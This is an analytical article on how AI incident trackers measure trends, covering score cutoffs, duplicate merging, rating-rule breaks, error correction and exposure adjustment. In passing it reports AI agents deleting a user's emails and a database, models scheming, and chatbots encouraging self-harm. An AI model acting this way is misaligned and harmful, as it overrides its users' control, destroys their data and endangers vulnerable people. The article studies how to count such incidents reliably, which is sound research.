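Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether chance or more discussion of AI could explain the rise in incidents. Chance is extremely unlikely to have produced a rise this large. More discussion of AI doesn't account for it either, at least on the measures they used. Posts that passed their first screen rose 1.7-fold and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, but the growth in incidents remained significant after they adjusted for both. They also describe using one model and one prompt for the whole period, so a change of rater doesn't explain the rise.

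The tests do not cover the cutoff of 5 out of 9, which 516 of the 698 incidents only just reached.

| Minimum score | Incidents over five months | Share of the published total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 100% |
| 6 | 182 | 26% |
| 7 | 30 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% |

A cutoff of 6 would remove about three quarters of the incidents. Its effect on growth can't be determined, because the paper gives scores for the whole period but not for each month. If incidents that scored 6 or more were distributed over time like the rest, there were about 17 in the first month and 83 in the last, which is still 4.9-fold growth. But the published totals are also consistent with 40 in both months, which is no growth, or with 5 in the first and 120 in the last, which is 24-fold growth.

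The number of incidents scored 4 is also missing, and these include the borderline posts that the Centre's prompt rounds down. If there were 100 in the first month and 100 in the last, counting them would bring the totals to 165 and 419, and growth would drop to 2.5-fold. If there were 20 in the first month and 300 in the last, growth would be 7.3-fold.

Because the score measures evidence, a change in how people post could also push incidents over the cutoff. If users learn to attach full screenshots instead of cropped ones, an incident that would have scored 4 can score 5 with no change in the AI's behaviour. The share of screened posts that scored at least 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, so moving roughly one post in 250 from 4 to 5 would account for all the growth in incidents beyond the growth in posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that better evidence could explain the rise, as could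 wider use of agents and a greater tendency among models to misbehave.

In its prompt, the Centre tells the model that scores of 7 to 9 should, over time, be "a reliable indicator of trends". Only 30 incidents reached that level, about six a month. At that average, monthly counts from two to 11 would be unsurprising, so only a very large rise would stand out. A lower cutoff would give the Centre enough incidents to measure a trend but make the trend depend more on borderline cases.

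Decisions about duplicates have a smaller effect. One incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 posts, so counting posts instead of incidents would have created a false spike. The Centre's software merges similar reports about the same product and the same action if they fall within 60 days of each other. As incidents become more frequent, the software is more likely to merge separate ones, so the count for the final month may be slightly too low. Manual checks can instead count the same incident more than once. Reviewers split a group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although they described one as a later report of the same database deletion and another as a follow-up on the same lost code.

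### What the later counts show

The Centre published new figures in August 2026. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. As daily averages, the earlier and new figures together look less like a steady climb.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
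| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The near-doubling in July mostly returned the count to its late-winter level, so the rise looks large mainly because it is measured from June. The Centre's previous peak was 10.5 incidents a day in March, and the rate for the 30 days to 7 August was only 8% higher.

The later counts also show that extending a short trend is risky. Shaffer Shane and colleagues fitted a growth rate of about 47% a month to their five months of data. If that rate had continued, July would have had around 2,000 incidents.

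The starting date of the running total is also unclear. IT之家 reports that the Centre had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. Its text gives no starting date, but its headline and Eastern Eye (2026) place the incidents in 2026. If the total instead goes back to October 2025 and includes the original 698, the Centre found 966 more in the 150 days after 12 March, or 6.4 a day, which is well below the rate in the last month of the original study.

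The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes deception and misalignment as worsening, but a higher count doesn't show that individual incidents became worse. To show that, the Centre would have to publish scores by month and the model and prompt it used for the later posts. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have released several new models since March, and switching to one of them as the rater could by itself have changed the count.

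### Breaks in a series

A break occurs when a tracker changes how it rates incidents, so that figures before and after the change aren't comparable. The most obvious cause is a change in the rounding rule. In the two-year example, a tracker that rounded down in year 1 and up in year 2 would report a rise from 20 to 69, while one that switched the other way would report a fall from 30 to 24. These are also the widest limits on growth, so changing the rule can distort a trend as much as knowing nothing about the ambiguous cases.

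Some analysts correct for a change of rule by rating one year under both rules and scaling the old figures by the ratio. In year 1, rounding up gives 1.5 times as many severe incidents as rounding down. Multiplying year 2's 24 incidents by 1.5 would give 36, but rounding up actually gives 69, because ambiguous cases made up a much larger share of year 2's incidents. A scaling factor from one year works only if the mix of cases stays the same.

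Adding categories of harm can also cause a break in the trend, as when the MIT AI Incident Tracker went from 10 categories to 13. One MIT chart sorts incidents by their highest rating in any category, so an error in a single category can determine that rating.

Suppose the model wrongly rates each category "severe" 2% of the time, and that these errors are independent. An incident with no severe harm then has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of getting at least one severe rating if there are ten categories, and a 23% chance (1 − 0.98¹³) if there are 13. In a database of 1,600 such incidents, adding the three categories would raise the expected number of false alarms from about 293 to about 370, even though the incidents themselves had not changed.

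The errors are probably not independent. A model that misreads an incident may raise several of its categories together, which would make the increase in false alarms smaller. If every misreading raised all the categories, the false-alarm rate would be 2% with either number of categories. The new categories also capture real harm that the old ones missed, such as psychological harm, so part of any increase would be correct. A second chart that uses only the original ten categories would help show how much of an increase comes from the wider scale.

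The tracker has rated all its incidents in 13 categories, so this break is between the current chart and anything researchers or journalists saved before the change, not between two years on the chart.

A trend can also mislead when the scale stays the same but the mix of incidents changes. An older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* stated that toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. According to MIT's current page, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reported incidents, after rising sharply since 2022. These incidents often involve malicious content. The "negligible" rating also covers incidents with no harm of that kind, so it would become rarer as the mix changed, even if the content in each case were no worse than before.

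#### The unfinished months

The latest part of a chart by incident date is usually incomplete. In a roundup for May to July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new records by incident date, not by the date editors created them. The earliest, in which an AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data, dates from 18 March. A chart drawn at the end of April would have missed it, and the bar for March would have grown later.

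Plotting records by the date they were added avoids this, but the chart then partly measures how busy the editors were. A better method is to compare periods using the records held at the same time after each period ended. For example, a tracker can compare the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 using the records it held 180 days after each quarter ended. This requires the tracker to save dated copies of its database. The method also makes the amount of ambiguity more comparable, because facts about both sets of incidents have had the same amount of time to emerge.

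### Re-rating old cases

The cleanest way to remove a break in the trend is to re-rate the old incidents under the new rule. How much work this takes depends on what changed in the rule and what the records contain.

If only the rounding rule has changed and each record includes the lowest and highest defensible levels, the tracker can calculate the whole series under either rule without anyone re-rating incidents. Without those levels, raters in the two-year example would have to review all 250 incidents to find the 55 ambiguous ones.

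A new model, prompt or scale can change the rating of any incident, including ones that looked clear before. An automated tracker can re-rate every incident, but a database with human raters may only be able to re-rate a random sample of all incidents from each year.

Re-rating has its own biases. Old incidents have often accumulated court documents and follow-up stories that recent ones lack, so the same rater may see more harm in them. Raters can reduce this problem by using only reports from a fixed period after each incident, such as the first 60 days. A newer language model may also have learned from its training data how an old case ended, even if the reports it is given don't include the outcome. This is harder to fix, but a tracker can look for it by checking the model's explanations for facts that don't appear in the reports.

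The tracker should keep the old series available after re-rating. If both versions show the same trend, readers can have more confidence in it. If they don't, readers should be able to see the difference, which replacing the old chart would hide.

### Correcting for known error rates

A tracker that has tested its rater against people can correct its totals for the rater's mistakes. It needs two rates. One is s, the proportion of truly severe incidents that the rater marks severe. The other is f, the proportion of all other incidents that the rater wrongly marks severe. If N is the number of incidents and T the number that are truly severe, then on average:

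number marked severe = s × T + f × (N − T)

Rearranging gives the corrected count:

T = (number marked severe − f × N) / (s − f)

Suppose the rater finds 80% of severe incidents and wrongly marks 5% of the others.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| Marked severe | 110 | 190 | 1.7 times |
| Severe after correction | 80 | 120 | 1.5 times |

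The uncorrected figure exaggerates the growth because false alarms rise with the total number of incidents. In year 2, 94 of the 190 marked incidents are false alarms. If total incidents had grown more slowly than severe ones, the same error rates would have made the growth look too small.

Missed cases distort a trend less than false alarms do. If the rater raised no false alarms but missed 20% of severe incidents in both years, each count would be 20% too low, but the percentage growth would be correct. The false-alarm rate is therefore more important to measure for someone who cares only about growth, as long as the proportion of missed cases stays steady.

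The rate f also has to be measured precisely. If f is really 3%, the corrected counts are about 104 and 169, and growth is 1.6 times. If it is 7%, they are about 55 and 68, and growth is 1.25 times. Estimating a rate near 5% to within two points takes about 450 incidents that people have judged not to be severe. The pilot study of the MIT tracker had ten incidents and the Centre's test had 52 posts, so both are far too small.

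The correction also doesn't remove the doubt about ambiguous cases. Its "truly severe" incidents are the ones that a human panel would call severe, so the error rates depend on whether the panel rounds up or down. The correction makes an automated series comparable with human ratings under a stated rule. The error rates can go out of date, for instance if a model that rated car crashes well is given many more chatbot cases, so a tracker needs to measure them again for each period.

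### Separating harm from exposure

Trends in incident data can mislead even if every incident is rated correctly, because more people may be using AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts mix three things: how likely people are to report an incident, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They call the amount of use "exposure", meaning the number of opportunities for harm.

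The method starts with a narrow question of the form "Among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur per period?" Analysts then estimate total harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as a complete register of vehicle crashes. Without one, analysts combine partial sources or ask experts for a range. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they should give no estimate. Confidence in the result equals confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

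Dividing harm by exposure shows whether each use is becoming more or less dangerous, which leads to four labels.

| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as a harmful event if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The direction and size of the trend depend heavily on what one counts.

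| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Distinct cases among those records | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

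Counting database records would have shown an almost tenfold rise. By the last measure, each conversation had become much safer, although the total number of harmful conversations still rose. Mengesha and colleagues therefore label the trend "Mitigating". (They print the final division upside down, as 3/1.7, but their answer of 0.55 is about right.) When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, the probability was 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% that the trend could not be classified.

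The improvement rests on less evidence than it appears to in the table. No company publishes the number of harmful conversations, so the researchers multiplied their exposure estimate by the share of poor responses that OpenAI reported for its own models, which was about 60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8%. When they divide harm by exposure, any mistake in the number of users cancels out, leaving essentially OpenAI's test results, which they applied to every other company's chatbot. They acknowledge this assumption and note that OpenAI's share of users had fallen from about 80% to 60%, so it matters more in 2025 than in 2024.

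Changes in reporting can also affect a trend. An incident reaches a database only if someone detects the harm, connects it to AI, keeps a record and discloses it, and the database then picks up the report and considers it in scope. If each of those six steps became 12% more likely to succeed, the number of recorded incidents would roughly double with no change in harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a steady bias cancels out of a growth figure. A database that always captures 5% of incidents will show the right growth, but one whose coverage rises from 5% to 10% will overstate it.

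The Centre can find an incident only if someone notices it and posts about it on X, and most of its 2026 cases came from software developers, as Eastern Eye notes. Incidents rose 4.9-fold while screened posts rose 1.7-fold, so incidents per screened post rose about 2.9-fold. That figure doesn't measure growth per use of an AI agent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figures for interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

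The OECD uses another substitute for exposure, the total volume of AI news. It says on its monitor's main page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share helps check whether incident coverage is growing only because interest in AI is growing. It doesn't show whether AI is becoming safer per use, since a surge in product announcements would also lower the share.

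Adjusting for exposure also does not solve the rounding problem. Suppose use of AI doubled between the two years of the invented example. If the tracker rounds down, severe incidents grew by a factor of 1.2, harm per use fell by 40%, and the trend is "Mitigating". If it rounds up, they grew by a factor of 2.3, harm per use rose by 15%, and the trend is "Escalating". The choice of rounding rule would therefore reverse the conclusion a government drew from the label.

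The method compares only two periods, so it would miss a change that reversed in between, such as the Centre's fall and recovery between March and July. It also works poorly for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't report their failures and nobody knows how many attempts there were. Mengesha and colleagues lacked the data to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and reporting that is more honest than charting the few attacks that made the news.

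### What to publish beside a trend

MIT warns users of its tracker to treat trends as indicative and to validate them through further analysis. Readers can do that only if they have the necessary figures. A tracker that publishes a trend in severe incidents should publish the following with it:

- The number of ambiguous cases in each period, and the severe count with all of them rounded down and all of them rounded up.
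- A best estimate between those limits, if raters recorded probabilities, with the assumption behind it.
- The number of incidents at every level in every period, including the level just below the cutoff. The Centre could settle much of the doubt about its 4.9-fold rise with one table of this kind.
- The rounding rule, scale, instructions and model in use, with a visible gap in the line wherever any of them changed. At least one period should have ratings from both before and after the change.
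- The rater's false-alarm and miss rates for each period, and the number of human-checked incidents behind them.
- The date that places an incident in a period, and how long after the end of each period the tracker took the count.
- An estimate of exposure, or a plain statement that none exists.
- Several earlier periods, so that readers can see whether the starting point was unusually low.

The headline can still be readable. In the invented example, if raters gave each ambiguous case a 30% chance of being severe, it could read: "Severe incidents rose from about 23 to about 38. Depending on how we treat unclear cases, the change could range from a 20% fall to a 245% rise. Unclear cases rose from 10 to 45."
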